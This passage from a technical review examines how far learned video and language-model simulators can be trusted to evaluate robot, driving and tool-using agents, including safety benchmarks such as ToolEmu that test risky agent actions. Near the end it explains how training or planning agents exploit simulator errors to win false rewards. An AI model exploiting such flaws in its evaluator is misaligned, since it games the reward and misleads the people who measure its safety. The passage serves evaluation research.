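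The method also assumes that other road users would have moved exactly as they did. Zhang and colleagues limit the test to one second partly because drivers take about that long to react. Over a longer period, the projected evidence would show a pedestrian still walking when they would have stopped for a slowing car. The method is also poorly suited to showing a collision that did not happen in the recording, because the recording contains no images of its effects.

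BranchDrive, which has thirteen futures for each moment of driving, covers a longer period. But its test is interventional, because the predictors receive the history and an action but not the expert's recorded future. Adding that future to the inputs would make the test counterfactual, though only approximately, because the reruns by Khanzada and colleagues are not exact resets.

### What developers mean by "counterfactual"

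Several developers describe their simulators as counterfactual, but they use the word for different abilities.

*Vista* (Gao, Yang and colleagues, 2024) says that its model can predict the "counterfactual consequences caused by abnormal actions" and gives two examples. In one, the car leaves the road and drives into a bush. In the other, it continues into a crossroads and a passing car stops to avoid it. Both start from an image and a new action, so they show interventional rather than counterfactual predictions, and neither has a true outcome to compare against. The stopping car could be a realistic reaction or another case of the optimism bias Vista showed in the accident study described earlier.

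Waymo (2026) comes closer to a true counterfactual. Its page on the Waymo World Model describes replaying a recorded drive along a new route, for example to ask whether the car could safely have driven on instead of yielding. The page gives evidence that the video stays realistic and consistent, but not that it preserves the events of the original drive. The model can also take the behaviour of other road users as an input, so engineers could enter the recorded movements to make sure that the red car appears. But to find out whether the car could have driven on, they can't simply keep those movements fixed, because the other driver might have reacted.

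Waymo contrasts its model with simulators that reconstruct a scene from its recording, which break down visually when the new route strays too far from the original. Reconstruction is a kind of abduction, since it draws on the whole recording. A generative model can still produce a convincing street far from the recorded route, but some of what it shows may be invented.

In *Genie 3*, Parker-Holder and Fruchter (2025) use "counterfactual" mainly for changes in the world rather than in the agent's action. A text prompt makes these changes, such as different weather or new objects and characters. They note that the agent doesn't necessarily cause these events, and that the model can't reproduce real places with perfect geographic accuracy, which seriously limits its use for reconstructing an incident. For the earlier Genie 2, Google DeepMind (2024) used "counterfactuals" for videos that start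 from the same frame and follow different actions, which is an interventional comparison. NVIDIA uses the word for night and snow versions of a scene in its driving simulator OmniDreams.

### Investigating incidents and auditing safety

A safety audit needs interventional predictions to estimate how often a policy would crash in situations like this one. A planner also needs them to choose its next action, because no later recording exists yet. Finding out whether a different action would have prevented a particular crash requires a counterfactual.

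Courts ask this second kind of question. Pearl gives the "but for" test in civil cases, under which a defendant is responsible if, more likely than not, the injury would have been avoided without the defendant's action. Suppose a car braked late and hit a pedestrian who stepped into the road. Suppose also that pedestrians step out in 5% of such situations, that late braking always leads to a collision when they do, and that earlier braking would prevent 40% of those collisions.

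| Braking | Collisions predicted from the history alone | Collisions if the pedestrian steps out |
|---|---|---|
| Late, as recorded | 5% | 100% |
| Earlier | 3% | 60% |

Earlier braking would have had a 40% chance of preventing the collision, which is too low to show that the late braking "more likely than not" caused the injury. A simulator that receives only the history shows no collision in 97% of its videos with earlier braking. Its predictions are accurate, but most of them describe drives in which nobody stepped out.

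Running the simulator with the recorded action first can expose this mistake. If the generated videos usually omit the accident that really happened, the results for another action do not apply to that accident. The simulator can also pass this check for the wrong reason, because sudden braking in the recorded action may lead the model to generate a pedestrian stepping out. The investigator should also check that the pedestrian still appears under the alternative action.

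Such uses still lack formal standards. A policy brief from Stanford's institute for human-centred AI (HAI) concludes that no existing benchmark is adequate for evaluating world models for safety-critical deployment. *Wayve's GAIA-3 generative world model now available for autonomous driving validation* (James, 2025) reports that the driving company Wayve and the University of Warwick are working on a government-funded project in Britain to validate generative world models for safety evaluation. Validating them for incident analysis would require recorded episodes with known alternative outcomes, some of them long enough for other road users to react.

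## Testing language models that simulate tools, users and text environments

A language model can simulate an environment without special training. *Democratizing Tool Learning with Environments Fully Simulated* (2026) prompts an 8-billion-parameter model to return an error if the agent's tool call is invalid, and otherwise to write output like the real tool's. No tool runs, so if the agent transfers money, the model writes a confirmation but there is no real account. The transfer is recorded only in the transcript, or in a separate summary of the state if the developers keep one.

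### Simulated tools in safety evaluation

Safety testers have used this method since ToolEmu, which Ruan and colleagues released in 2023. GPT-4 simulated the tools, including banking software, patient records and smart locks. As *Check Yourself Before You Wreck Yourself* (2025) explains, the user's instructions in ToolEmu are harmless but omit important details, so the danger is that the agent acts on an unwarranted assumption. An adversarial version of the simulator creates situations where the agent is more likely to fail.

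*Taxonomy and Consistency Analysis of Safety Benchmarks for AI Agents* (2026) reports that ToolEmu has 311 tools and 144 test cases and takes about 15 minutes, compared with 8 hours with real sandboxes. Human reviewers confirmed 68.8% of the failures that ToolEmu found as real-world risks. This figure doesn't measure how many dangerous actions went unnoticed because the simulated tool returned a harmless result.

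Later evaluations simulate tools in different ways. OASIS, the benchmark in *How Brittle is Agent Safety?* (2025), has 53 general-purpose tools. Each task comes with outputs prepared in advance, and the sandbox returns the one that matches the agent's query. *SafeSearch* (2025) simulates unreliable search results because manipulating real search rankings could harm other people. In *Delegated Misalignment* (2026), the sandbox answers each call with a well-formed reply, and the session continues as if the call had succeeded. This method can test what an agent attempts, but not whether the attempt would have worked.

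### How the fault appears in text

The most obvious failure is when the simulator reports an invalid call as successful. *EnvSimBench* (Liu, Hui and colleagues, 2026) gives an example in which Claude Sonnet 4.6 wrote "Workout scheduled successfully" when the correct reply was an error. Other failures appear only later, such as when a deleted file is back in the next listing. A simulated customer might also thank the agent for a refund the agent has just refused.

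Training can cause such faults in ways specific to text. *Qwen-AgentWorld* (2026) trained two models to simulate seven kinds of software environment. It removed recorded turns in which a click or key press changed nothing on the screen, usually because the system was slow, since those turns would have taught the models to copy the old screen whatever the agent did. It also used a language model as a judge to reward realistic replies, and the simulator learned to insert phrases such as "operation completed successfully" because they raised its score. One countermeasure was to check some replies with ordinary code.

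Lost or invented facts also accumulate. According to *State-Grounded Multi-Agent Synthetic Data Generation for Tool-Augmented LLMs* (2026), a simulator without an explicit record of the state may invent an account or a transaction and then build on it in later replies.

### Changes caused by the action and changes that follow

In *Can Language Models Serve as Text-Based World Simulators?*, Wang, Todd and colleagues (2024) made an early measurement of how well language models simulate environments directly. They collected 76,369 transitions from 31 text games and tested GPT-4 on 2,954 of them. Each game state was a structured list of objects and their properties.

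One test of GPT-4 as a simulator of text environments separated the direct effects of an agent's action from changes the environment makes by itself. If the agent turns on the tap above a cup, the action changes the tap from off to on, and the cup then fills without any further action. When something had to change, GPT-4 correctly predicted at most 77.1% of the direct effects and 49.7% of the environment's own changes. Its best score for predicting both in one step was 59.9%. This resembles the behavior of some robot simulators, where the gripper moves as commanded but the cup stays still.

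The design is still useful, although GPT-4 is long out of date. Wang, Todd and colleagues reported cases where the state changed separately from cases where it didn't. A program that always copied the old state would get all the unchanged cases right and all the changed ones wrong, so a single average would depend mostly on the mix of cases.

### The right message with the wrong state

Liu and colleagues applied a similar test to software tools. They ran 400 tool calls in 167 small environments and recorded what happened. Each of seven models received the full state before the call and the tool's code, then predicted the tool's message and the changes to the stored data. These are the ranges across the models:

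| Type of call | Number | Message exactly right | New state exactly right |
|---|---|---|---|
| Must fail | 20 | 15–95% | 100% |
| Valid, changes nothing | 80 | 65–84% | 99–100% |
| 1–2 changes | 50 | 10–96% | 22–50% |
| 3–6 changes | 200 | 12.5–81.5% | 8.5–17.5% |
| 7–12 changes | 50 | 8–74% | 4–28% |

The perfect state scores on failing calls are weak evidence, because a model that never predicts any change would also get 100% in the first two rows. Such a model would get 25% on the whole benchmark, where the best of the seven models got 42.3%. Many of the models predicted no change for some calls that should have made five or more changes.

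An agent often cannot notice the mistake. On calls with exactly five changes, the model GLM-5 got 90% of the messages right but only 2% of the states. The low message scores are less serious because two of the models often gave the right text without the structure around it.

The state scores are strict, because one wrong value makes the whole state wrong. For a call that verified a one-time passcode, Qwen3.5 identified all five fields that changed, but its timestamp was 34 seconds off, and it could not have known the right one. Values set at run time, like this timestamp, appear in only 23–28% of the failures on calls with three or more changes, so they can't explain most of those failures. Models also tended to leave out newly created records, such as log entries. In one case, four models gave a returned piece of equipment the same plausible status, but the tool's code used a different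 one. The models ran with extended reasoning switched off, so these scores may understate what they can do.

*Qwen-AgentWorld* includes a broader benchmark, with 2,170 turns from real sessions in terminals, websites, search engines and other software. A judge compares each predicted reply with the real one, and the best model scored 58.71 out of 100. Each history is paired only with the action a capable agent took, so a good score has the same weakness as one computed on expert recordings of robots.

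### Replaying and forking whole sessions

Li, Wang and colleagues (2025) used a form of matched replay in *From Word to World*. They trained simulators on sessions recorded from GPT-4o, let various agents act in the simulators, and then repeated the same actions in the real environment. Their main measure divides the success rate on replay by the agent's normal success rate in the real environment. In TextWorld, a set of text games, this ratio averaged 0.92 for one simulator.

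That average hides many false successes. GPT-4o mini won 100% of its TextWorld games in the simulator, but only 69% of the same action sequences won when replayed in the real games. Nearly a third of the simulated wins were therefore false, which is an example of optimism bias. Ignored actions may not be the only cause, because the simulator did not receive the full starting state of each game and had to guess some of the surroundings.

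More varied training data helped with weaker agents. In SciWorld, a simulated science environment, the ratio for GPT-4o mini was 0.49 when the simulator had trained on 4,000 sessions from GPT-4o alone, and 0.81 when the same number of sessions came from four different agents. The success rates on replay were only 6% and 10%, so the ratios are imprecise.

Wang, Gao and colleagues (2026), in *Long-Horizon Textual World Modeling through Structured Reasoning*, measured action sensitivity more directly. They took 60 histories of simulated companies and continued each for ten weeks in three ways: aggressive growth, cost cutting, and no particular strategy. They gave a model the shared history and the decisions from one continuation, and had it predict the company's cash, subscribers, enterprise seats and open issues.

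The score is how much closer the prediction was to its own branch's outcome than to the other branches' outcomes, minus the same figure for a forecast made without knowing the branch. The paper's own model scored +0.024 on an accuracy scale from 0 to 1, a small effect but unlikely to be due to chance (p < 0.001). Two models that predicted directly from the raw history scored −0.036 and −0.040. The score of a model that ignores actions can depend on where its forecast falls among the three outcomes, so the negative scores may not mean that these two models responded in the wrong direction.

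This problem was hard to see from ordinary accuracy scores. For predictions one week ahead on the main test set, copying the last known state scored 90.1 out of 100, and the two raw-history models scored 89.0 and 92.5. For predictions ten weeks ahead, copying scored 59.2 and the two models scored 74.8 and 70.3. The models had clearly learned something about how companies develop, but the tests on forked histories showed no evidence that they used the agent's decisions correctly.

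There appears to be no published equivalent for simulated tools or users. *EnvSimBench* and *Qwen-AgentWorld* score recorded calls and do not compare alternative calls from the same state.

### Simulated users

Many benchmarks also use a language model to play the customer. *Mind the Sim2Real Gap in User Simulation for Agentic Tasks* (Zhou, Sun and colleagues, 2026) compared 31 simulated users with 451 people on 165 customer-service tasks from τ-bench, using the same agent throughout. The agent succeeded in 63.6% of tasks with people. It did better with most of the general-purpose models, reaching 77.8% with some. The simulated customers gave more information at the start and complained less. GPT-4o was polite in 49% of its turns, compared with 15% for people.

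These results are consistent with simulated users going along with whatever the agent does, but they do not test for that fault specifically. Zhou and colleagues counted reactions such as accusations and changes of approach across all turns, not only those after an agent's mistake. They note that their measure therefore does not show how users respond to a particular failure.

*Lost in Simulation* (Seshadri, Cahyawijaya and colleagues, 2026) compared simulated users with people recruited in the United States, India, Kenya and Nigeria on τ-bench's retail tasks. Changing only the model that played the user changed the agent's success rate by up to 9 percentage points. The agent succeeded less often with simulated users than with people on hard tasks, and more often on moderately difficult ones.

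*UserProxyBench* (2026) scores the simulated user separately from the agent. In one example, the user gives a phone number before the agent has asked for it. If the user would give the number whatever the agent said, the agent gets credit for collecting information without having to ask the right question.

A direct test would be to stop a conversation just before the agent's reply and continue it in two ways. In one version the agent returns the correct item, and in the other it announces that it has returned the wrong one. The tester generates several customer replies to each version, then runs the same guessing test as for the gripper videos, with a judge who sees only those replies. Giving the same two versions to real people would show how strongly the simulated customer should react.

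### A test with a file-deletion command

Suppose a simulated Linux terminal has listed a folder with two files, notes.txt and report.txt, and a subfolder called old. The command `rm` deletes files. The tester tries five commands, each from the same transcript, and follows each with `ls`, which lists the folder:

| Command | Correct reply | Correct listing afterwards |
|---|---|---|
| `rm notes.txt` | Nothing | old, report.txt |
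| `rm report.txt` | Nothing | notes.txt, old |
| `rm note.txt` (misspelt) | Error: no such file | All three |
| `rm old` | Error: it is a directory | All three |
| `rm -f note.txt` | Nothing, because `-f` suppresses the error | All three |

The first two commands differ in one argument. A successful `rm` prints nothing, so even a perfect simulator gives the same immediate reply to both, and only the listings show whether a simulator used the argument.

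The next two commands must fail. A test should score the reply and the listing together, because a simulator that always gives an empty reply gets three of the five replies right, and one that always lists all three items gets three of the five listings right. A simulator with both faults gets both the reply and the listing right only for the last command, so its combined score is 20%.

The tester can check whether the deletion lasts by running unrelated commands after `rm notes.txt` and then trying to print the file with `cat notes.txt`, which should return an error. The same session without the deletion serves as a control, because a simulator that loses every file would otherwise pass. In the session with the deletion, the tester can then create an empty file with the old name, using `touch notes.txt`, and print it. If the old text appears, the simulator has failed to preserve the deletion.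 Repeating the test with 5, 20 and 100 unrelated commands shows how long the deletion lasts.

Running the same commands in a real sandbox gives the correct answers, provided the sandbox and the simulator start with the same files. For simulated apps, *MCP-Persona* (2026) reconstructs the state before each recorded call and loads it into the simulator, so that a missing record does not look like a mistake in the simulator's logic. The sandbox run also captures changes that the environment makes by itself. For example, if a backup program restores deleted files every minute, a deleted file should reappear.

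Some simulators keep a separate record of the state, which the tester can inspect directly, but this record can also be wrong. In *Toward Scalable Verifiable Reward* (2026), a language model updates the record, and replacing that model with a weaker one raised the rate of invented tool output from 1.33% to 3.61%. The tester should therefore check that the record matches the sandbox and that the simulator's replies match the record.

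*Firefly* (2026) avoids invented replies by reusing stored outputs from real tools and returning an error when none fits. This should help with commands that must fail, but it can reject valid calls that nobody recorded. The test set therefore needs some valid but unusual commands, such as deleting a file with a space in its name.

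## Judging a policy's performance and safety in the simulator

When engineers use a learned simulator to estimate how often a policy succeeds or does harm, faults in the simulator can make the estimate wrong.

### The procedure

1. Photograph a set of real starting scenes and write an instruction for each.
2. Run the policy in a closed loop in the simulator, starting from each photograph, until the episode ends.
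3. Have a person or a vision-language model judge whether the video shows the task completed.
4. Average the verdicts to get a success rate.
5. Run the policy on the real robot from the same starts, for at least some of the scenes, and compare.

The survey *Physical AI* (2026) points out that the result reflects the judge's errors as well as the simulator's, and a judge may accept a failed attempt. The score also can't cover anything the judge doesn't see. In *WorldGym* (Quevedo, Sharma and colleagues, 2026), a Stanford-led study, the judge is a vision-language model. According to *Video World Models Need Predictable Latents*, which reused the test, the released code gives this judge only the first, middle and last frames of a 40-frame rollout. These can show whether a carrot ended up on a plate but can easily miss the arm brushing someone's hand on the way.

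Some studies do not run the policy in a closed loop with the simulator. *DreamTrue*, for instance, gave its simulators 240 action sequences that four policies had already chosen. This is an easier test because early mistakes cannot affect later actions.

### Measuring agreement with real trials

Most studies report the Pearson correlation between the real success rates Rᵢ of several policies and their rates Pᵢ in the simulator:

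r = Σ (Rᵢ − R̄)(Pᵢ − P̄) / √( Σ (Rᵢ − R̄)² · Σ (Pᵢ − P̄)² )

R̄ and P̄ are the averages over the policies. A value of 1 means the points lie exactly on a rising straight line, and 0 means there is no linear relationship.

Many studies add the mean maximum rank violation (MMRV), which measures how badly the simulator misorders the policies:

MMRV = (1/n) Σᵢ maxⱼ |Rᵢ − Rⱼ| · 1[the simulator orders i and j wrongly]

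The last factor is 1 if the order is wrong and 0 otherwise. For each policy, the formula finds the largest real gap between it and any policy that the simulator puts on the wrong side of it, then averages these gaps. Swapping two nearly equal policies therefore costs little. Here are two invented simulators and three policies:

| | Weak policy | Average policy | Strong policy | r | MMRV |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
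| Real success | 20% | 50% | 80% | – | – |
| Simulator that flatters weak policies | 50% | 65% | 80% | 1 | 0 |
| Simulator that swaps two policies | 20% | 80% | 50% | 0.5 | 0.20 |

The flattering simulator scores perfectly on both measures even though it overstates the weak policy's success rate by 30 percentage points. Adding the same amount to every simulated rate changes neither measure. This may not matter to a developer choosing between policies, but anyone who needs to know how often a policy fails should also check the average gap between the real and simulated rates.

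### Google DeepMind's Veo study

*Evaluating Gemini Robotics Policies in a Veo World Simulator* (Gemini Robotics Team, 2025) reports one of the largest comparisons between simulated and real robot results. The team adapted Google's video generator Veo 2 to predict the views of four cameras around a two-armed robot from the robot's planned poses. They then compared simulated results for eight checkpoints (saved versions) of a policy with results from more than 1,600 real trials.

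The main test has five tasks, such as putting grapes into one compartment of a box, and 80 combinations of scene and instruction. Some instructions contain spelling mistakes or are in another language. Each simulated episode lasts eight seconds, and people judged whether it succeeded.

The simulator ranked the eight checkpoints well, and its success rates rose with the real ones. Unlike many of the models in earlier sections, it underestimated the real rates overall. Individual videos could still show false successes if false failures outnumbered them. The team also shows a video in which a new object appears from nowhere while the gripper is handling another.

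In a further test, the team used an image editor to add a coloured cloth, a small soft toy, a large soft toy or an unfamiliar object for the robot to pick up, then rebuilt the edited scenes in reality. For the policy that had done best in ordinary scenes, the simulator correctly predicted that the toys would reduce performance the least and the unfamiliar object the most. Across the four kinds of change, the correlation between predicted and real success rates was 0.86 and the MMRV was 0.06.

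Those two figures are weaker evidence than they look. With only four data points, a correlation at least this far from zero would arise by chance about 14% of the time. A perfect ranking would have an MMRV of 0. If a single swapped pair caused the 0.06, that pair's real success rates differed by 12 percentage points.

The videos also showed how the policy failed. Many failures with unfamiliar objects occurred because the policy went for a familiar object instead. When told to put a pink brush in a bowl, for example, it reached for a banana. A developer can use this information to improve the policy even if the predicted success rate is wrong.

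### High correlations, wrong success rates

*Masked Visual Actions for Unified World Modeling* (Alzayer, Huang and colleagues, 2026) reports a correlation of 0.982 between success rates in its video model and in a physics simulator of kitchen tasks. But the video model's rates were consistently too high, even though the people judging the videos counted any progress without contact as a failure.

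Other recent correlations are just as high. *Scalable Robot Policy Evaluation via Autoregressive Video World Models* reports a correlation of 0.989 between eight policies' results in its simulator and their scores on a leaderboard of real trials. *PrimeSim* (2026) reports 0.99 for eight policies, using true rates from a physics simulator. It also ranked all eight correctly and was off by only 2.8 points on average, so a learned simulator can also estimate the rates themselves accurately.

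The choice of policies affects these correlations. Success rates for the eight policies in *PrimeSim* range from 29.3% to 85.0%, and a wide range makes a high correlation easier to reach. But developers often have to choose between versions that differ by only a few percentage points.

There are also few real trials to compare against. *PlayWorld* (2026) compared its simulator with 20 real trials per policy and found a correlation of 0.88. If a policy succeeds in 10 of 20 trials, its true success rate could plausibly be anywhere from about 30% to 70%. *PlayWorld* also compares how often each kind of failure occurs in the simulator and in reality. This is useful because two policies with the same success rate can differ greatly in safety if one drops objects and the other hits people.

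A simulator can have a large error and still rank policies correctly. If V is a policy's true success rate and b is the simulator's error for that policy, the simulated difference between policies A and B is

(V_A + b_A) − (V_B + b_B) = (V_A − V_B) + (b_A − b_B)

*World Models Need Not Be Right to Rank Policies Right* (2026) emphasises that only differences between the policies' errors can change their order, because an error that is the same for every policy cancels out.

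In practice, the simulator's errors often differ between policies. *GroundedDream* (2026) ran several checkpoints of one policy in two simulators that lacked its corrections. Both overestimated success, most of all for the weaker checkpoints, which made the checkpoints look more alike. In *DreamTrue*, the line fitted to earlier simulators' results gives a simulated success rate of about 18% for a policy whose true rate is 10%, and about 91% for one whose true rate is 90%.

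*PrimeSim* tested another simulator that instead underestimated the three best policies by 12 to 18 points, which again makes good and bad policies look more similar than they are.

### WorldGym: from noisy actions to real robots

An early version of WorldGym measured what happens when a policy's actions move away from the training data. The researchers took OpenVLA, a robot policy that had produced part of the simulator's training data, and added random noise to its actions. A physics simulator supplied the true success rates. The top row here is the average of four groups of tasks:

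| Policy | True success | Success in the learned simulator |
|---|---|---|
| OpenVLA, no added noise | 0.67 | 0.42 |
| Noise level 0.1 | 0.09 | 0.50 |
| Noise level 0.2 | 0.06 | 0.28 |
| Noise level 0.5 | 0.00 | 0.12 |

The simulator underestimated the ordinary policy's performance and overestimated that of all three noisy policies, as one would expect from a model that tends to show success after unfamiliar actions. The early version stresses that the simulator still ranked the noisy policies correctly.

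The top row makes that ranking less reassuring. A little noise cut the true success rate from 0.67 to 0.09, but the simulated rate rose from 0.42 to 0.50. The rise may be chance, since the 0.50 has a standard error of 0.15, but the simulator clearly did not reproduce the drop. Even the order of the noisy policies is uncertain, because their true rates of 0.09 and 0.06 are too close to tell apart with standard errors of 0.05 and 0.06.

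The abstract of the published version reports a high correlation with real robots and correct rankings across policy versions, sizes and checkpoints. It does not mention the overestimates for noisy actions. Papernotes' *WorldGym*, an online summary, gives the main results for 17 tasks with ten trials each:

| Policy | Real success | Success in the learned simulator |
|---|---|---|
| RT-1-X | 18.5% | 15.5% |
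| Octo | 20.0% | 23.8% |
| OpenVLA | 70.6% | 67.4% |

These rates are much closer to the true ones, and the order is right. However, Octo and RT-1-X are too similar to tell apart with 170 trials each, so the result mainly shows that OpenVLA is far better than the other two in both settings.

The two versions are compatible because the published table covers trained policies acting normally, while the early test disturbed a policy until it nearly always failed. *Reading, Writing, Sharing, and Interacting with the World through Video* (2026), a survey, concludes more generally that agreement depends on which policies the testers choose. A simulator tuned on familiar checkpoints may misrank a policy that reaches new situations or exploits a flaw in the simulator.

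### How a good ranking can hide danger

Suppose that one driving policy really crashes in 10% of runs and another in 1%. The table shows what an engineer would see in two simulators that erase crashes:

| | Riskier policy | Safer policy |
|---|---|---|
| Real crash rate | 10% | 1% |
| Simulator erases 90% of all crashes | 1% | 0.1% |
| Simulator erases 95% of the riskier policy's crashes and 30% of the safer policy's | 0.5% | 0.7% |

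With even erasure, the simulator ranks the policies correctly, but the riskier policy would pass a safety limit of 2%. With uneven erasure, 70% of the safer policy's crashes survive in the simulator but only 5% of the riskier policy's do, so the riskier policy appears slightly safer. The order reverses whenever the safer policy's surviving share is more than ten times the riskier policy's.

Running more simulations would only make an engineer more confident in the wrong answer, even if they did the more than 20,000 runs of each policy needed to distinguish 0.5% from 0.7% reliably.

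The simulator can still rank the policies correctly by success. Suppose that the riskier policy reaches its destination in 70% of real runs and the safer one in 90%, and that every erased crash becomes an arrival. With uneven erasure, the simulated success rates are 79.5% and 90.3%. A study that compared only success rates would find the ranking correct and would not detect that the crash rates were in the wrong order.

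The percentages are invented, but a simulator could plausibly erase a larger share of a reckless policy's crashes than of a careful policy's. A reckless policy is likely to crash after unusual actions, for which the simulator has little training data. A careful policy may crash mostly because of other drivers, in situations that the data may cover better. Agreement on success therefore cannot replace a direct check for harm, such as the paired failure test described earlier.

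### Finding a hazard and finding none

The Gemini Robotics Team also used their simulator to search for unsafe behaviour. They generated scenes with a hazard, such as a knife or a person's hand, and paired each with an ambiguous instruction. They left out obviously dangerous requests, such as pouring bleach on an electronic device, because a filter can reject those without running the policy.

In one simulated scene, the robot was told to grab a red block quickly, and its gripper touched a person's hand. In another, the robot closed a laptop with a pair of scissors still on it, which could break the screen. The team rebuilt these scenes with real props, and the real robot behaved in the same unsafe way.

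A hazard found like this is useful even if the simulator is unreliable. Engineers can check it with a dummy hand and a broken laptop, and a false alarm wastes only the time spent checking. The search can also cover many more scenes than anyone could safely set up.

A search that finds no hazards is much harder to interpret. *Evaluating Gemini Robotics Policies in a Veo World Simulator* does not report how many hazards the simulator missed. To estimate that, the team would have had to rebuild in the real world a sample of the scenes that looked safe in the simulator and count how many were unsafe.

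The importance of this number is easy to calculate. If a policy really crashes in a share c of runs, and the simulator depicts a share s of those crashes, a crash appears in a share c × s of simulated runs. After 1,000 independent runs without a crash, c × s is below about 0.3% at 95% confidence, so c is below 0.3% divided by s:

| Share of real crashes the simulator depicts | Upper limit on the real crash rate after 1,000 clean runs |
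|---|---|
| 100% | 0.3% |
| 86% | 0.35% |
| 9% | 3.3% |
| 0% | None |

The 86% and 9% figures are the shares of real collisions that the neutral world model and Vista, respectively, showed in the dashcam study described earlier. For Vista, 1,000 simulated runs without a crash would still be compatible with a real crash in one of every 30 drives. The real rate may be even higher, because the dashcam clips began half a second before impact and supplied the car's real path, whereas a longer rollout gives the simulator more chances to leave out the crash.

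The calculation also assumes that the judge notices every crash in the videos, that the test scenes resemble those the policy will meet, and that s was measured for the same kind of harm. A simulator that depicts collisions with cars well may still depict collisions with pedestrians badly.

### Correcting the score with a few real trials

If the simulator's errors are measurable, it is possible to subtract them. Badithela, Snyder and colleagues (2025), in *Reliable and Scalable Robot Policy Evaluation with Imperfect Simulators*, do this with a method from statistics called prediction-powered inference. They run the policy both in the simulator and in reality on n scenes, and only in the simulator on N more. The simplest version of their estimate is

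estimated success = (1/N) Σ fⱼ + (1/n) Σ (Yᵢ − fᵢ)

where f is the score in the simulator and Y is the real score. The first sum covers the N extra scenes, and the second covers the n scenes with both results.

Suppose a policy is tested on 50 scenes both in simulation and in reality, and succeeds in 78% of the simulated runs but only 60% of the real ones. The simulator overestimates success on those scenes by 18 points. If the policy succeeds in 80% of 1,000 extra simulated runs, its estimated real success rate is 80 − 18 = 62%. This estimate is correct on average however biased the simulator is, provided the scenes with real trials are a random sample. Badithela and colleagues also calculate a confidence interval that remains valid with small samples.

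They tested the method on a real robot arm, with a physics simulator rather than a video model. They gave one policy, which had learned only to put a tomato on a plate, other objects to pick up. Combining real results for 60 objects, each averaged over five attempts, with simulated results for 700 more gave a confidence interval 0.16 wide, compared with 0.187 from the real results alone. The method saved over 25% of the real testing needed to get the narrower interval without a simulator.

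The saving depends on how well the simulator predicts which scenes a policy will fail in:

| Policy and scenes | Correlation between real and simulated scores | Real trials saved |
|---|---|---|
| Tomato policy with other objects | 0.72 | Over 25% |
| General policy, four starting positions | 0.59 | Over 20% |
| General policy, three easier starting positions | −0.05 | None |

The reason is that the correction is itself uncertain. Simulation helps only if the difference Y − f varies less from scene to scene than Y does, which requires

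correlation > (spread of f) / (2 × spread of Y)

where the spread is the standard deviation. If the real and simulated scores vary equally, the correlation has to exceed 0.5.

This correlation is across scenes for a single policy, whereas the figures near 0.99 above are across policies. A simulator could rank eight policies perfectly and still be useless for the correction if it does not predict which scenes are hard. Testers should therefore compute both correlations. Badithela and colleagues leave video models to future work, so it is still unclear how much the method would save with them.

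The method works poorly for rare harms. If a policy crashes in 1% of runs, there is a 55% chance that 60 real runs will include no crashes. The correction then has no example of a crash that the simulator missed, and the confidence interval has to stay wide to allow for one. A policy that crashes in 10% of runs would almost certainly crash at least once in 60, so a small number of real trials would expose the riskier policy in the example above.

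A more cautious approach is to use the simulator only to choose what to test next. *World Models Need Not Be Right to Rank Policies Right* proposes RAVEL, a method that uses simulated runs to choose the order in which to compare policies but rejects a policy based only on real results. A bad simulator then wastes some trials, but it cannot by itself cause a good policy to be rejected.

### What developers and regulators do

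1X, a maker of humanoid robots, uses its world model to choose between checkpoints and reports that the model evaluated them more accurately with more data from robots acting autonomously. A wrong choice does fairly little harm, because the chosen checkpoint still goes through real-world tests.

Driving companies have more ambitious uses in mind, including Waymo's replays of recorded drives along new routes and Wayve's validation work with its GAIA-3 model. The Gemini Robotics Team cites GAIA-3 as a parallel demonstration of evaluating safety with edited scenes. If such a model shows a near miss, engineers can stage the scene on a test track. To claim that a policy is safe, they would also need to know what share of real crashes the model reproduces when given the same starting scene and driving actions.

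According to *Reading, Writing, Sharing, and Interacting with the World through Video*, NVIDIA's OmniDreams generates the camera images inside a conventional simulator, AlpaSim, which handles traffic and physics separately. AlpaSim can therefore register a collision from the vehicles' positions even if the generated image doesn't show it. But the policy still reacts to the image, so if the image omits a pedestrian, the policy could drive on where it would have braked on a real road.

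Regulation (EU) 2022/1426 sets the technical rules for approving fully automated vehicles. Manufacturers can include virtual tests in their evidence if they show that their simulation tools are credible for that purpose, which includes validating them against physical tests. For a learned simulator, a high correlation between simulated and real success rates would be weak evidence for a claim about collisions. More relevant evidence would come from running physical tests with dummies and soft targets, in which the car sometimes brakes too late, and counting how many of the resulting impacts the simulator reproduces.

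## Training agents in the simulator and repairing one that ignores actions

A simulator's errors do more damage when an agent trains or plans in it than when an engineer only evaluates a policy in it, because the agent adapts its behaviour to whatever the simulator rewards.

### What an agent learns from a faulty simulator

Reinforcement learning makes an action more likely if it earned more reward than usual. In its simplest form, the average update to the policy is

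E[(R − b) · ∇ log π(a | s)]

where R is the reward, b is a baseline such as the average reward, and π(a | s) is the probability of choosing action a in situation s. If the simulator shows the same future for every action, and the reward depends only on that future, R is unrelated to a. The average update is then exactly zero. Individual updates still vary by chance, so the policy drifts. Many reward formulas also subtract a little for effort. In that case the agent does learn something, namely to hold still, since the cup rises whatever the arm does.

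A planner has the same difficulty. In their Minecraft tests, Gan and colleagues had a planner search for the action sequence **a** with the lowest cost:

J(**a**) = (1/K) Σ ‖ẑₜ₊ₖ(**a**) − gₜ₊ₖ‖

Here ẑ is the predicted future and g is a reference recording of the task done properly, both represented as internal vectors. If ẑ doesn't depend on **a**, every action sequence has the same cost and the choice among them is arbitrary.

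Suppose the simulator shows a false success, with the cup rising whether the gripper closes around it or beside it. Both actions then earn the same reward, so the agent doesn't learn to aim. If closing beside the cup is slightly quicker, the agent learns to do that instead of grasping it.

### Why optimisation finds the errors

Suppose 10 of 1,000 candidate grasps would really lift the cup. The simulator correctly shows those 10 succeeding, but it also shows success for 50 of the 990 that would fail. It is right about 95% of the candidates, so an engineer testing grasps at random would find few errors. But a planner picks from the 60 that appear to work, and its choice fails 83% of the time. The failure rate is higher on harder tasks, because fewer grasps really work while the number of false successes doesn't fall.

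More search also makes an agent more likely to find the simulator's errors. If no available action sequence works but the simulator shows a false success for 0.1% of them, a planner that tries 9,000 sequences, as in AnyGoal, will find about nine false successes. A policy in training also searches, over thousands of episodes, and each update moves it towards the actions that were rewarded. Agents learned to exploit the Doom simulator this way when its randomness was almost off.

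### Penalising the unfamiliar

Researchers in offline reinforcement learning, where an agent learns from fixed recordings without new trials, faced this problem before video simulators were common. Yu, Thomas and colleagues (2020), in *MOPO*, subtract a penalty from the predicted reward:

r̃(s, a) = r̂(s, a) − λ · u(s, a)

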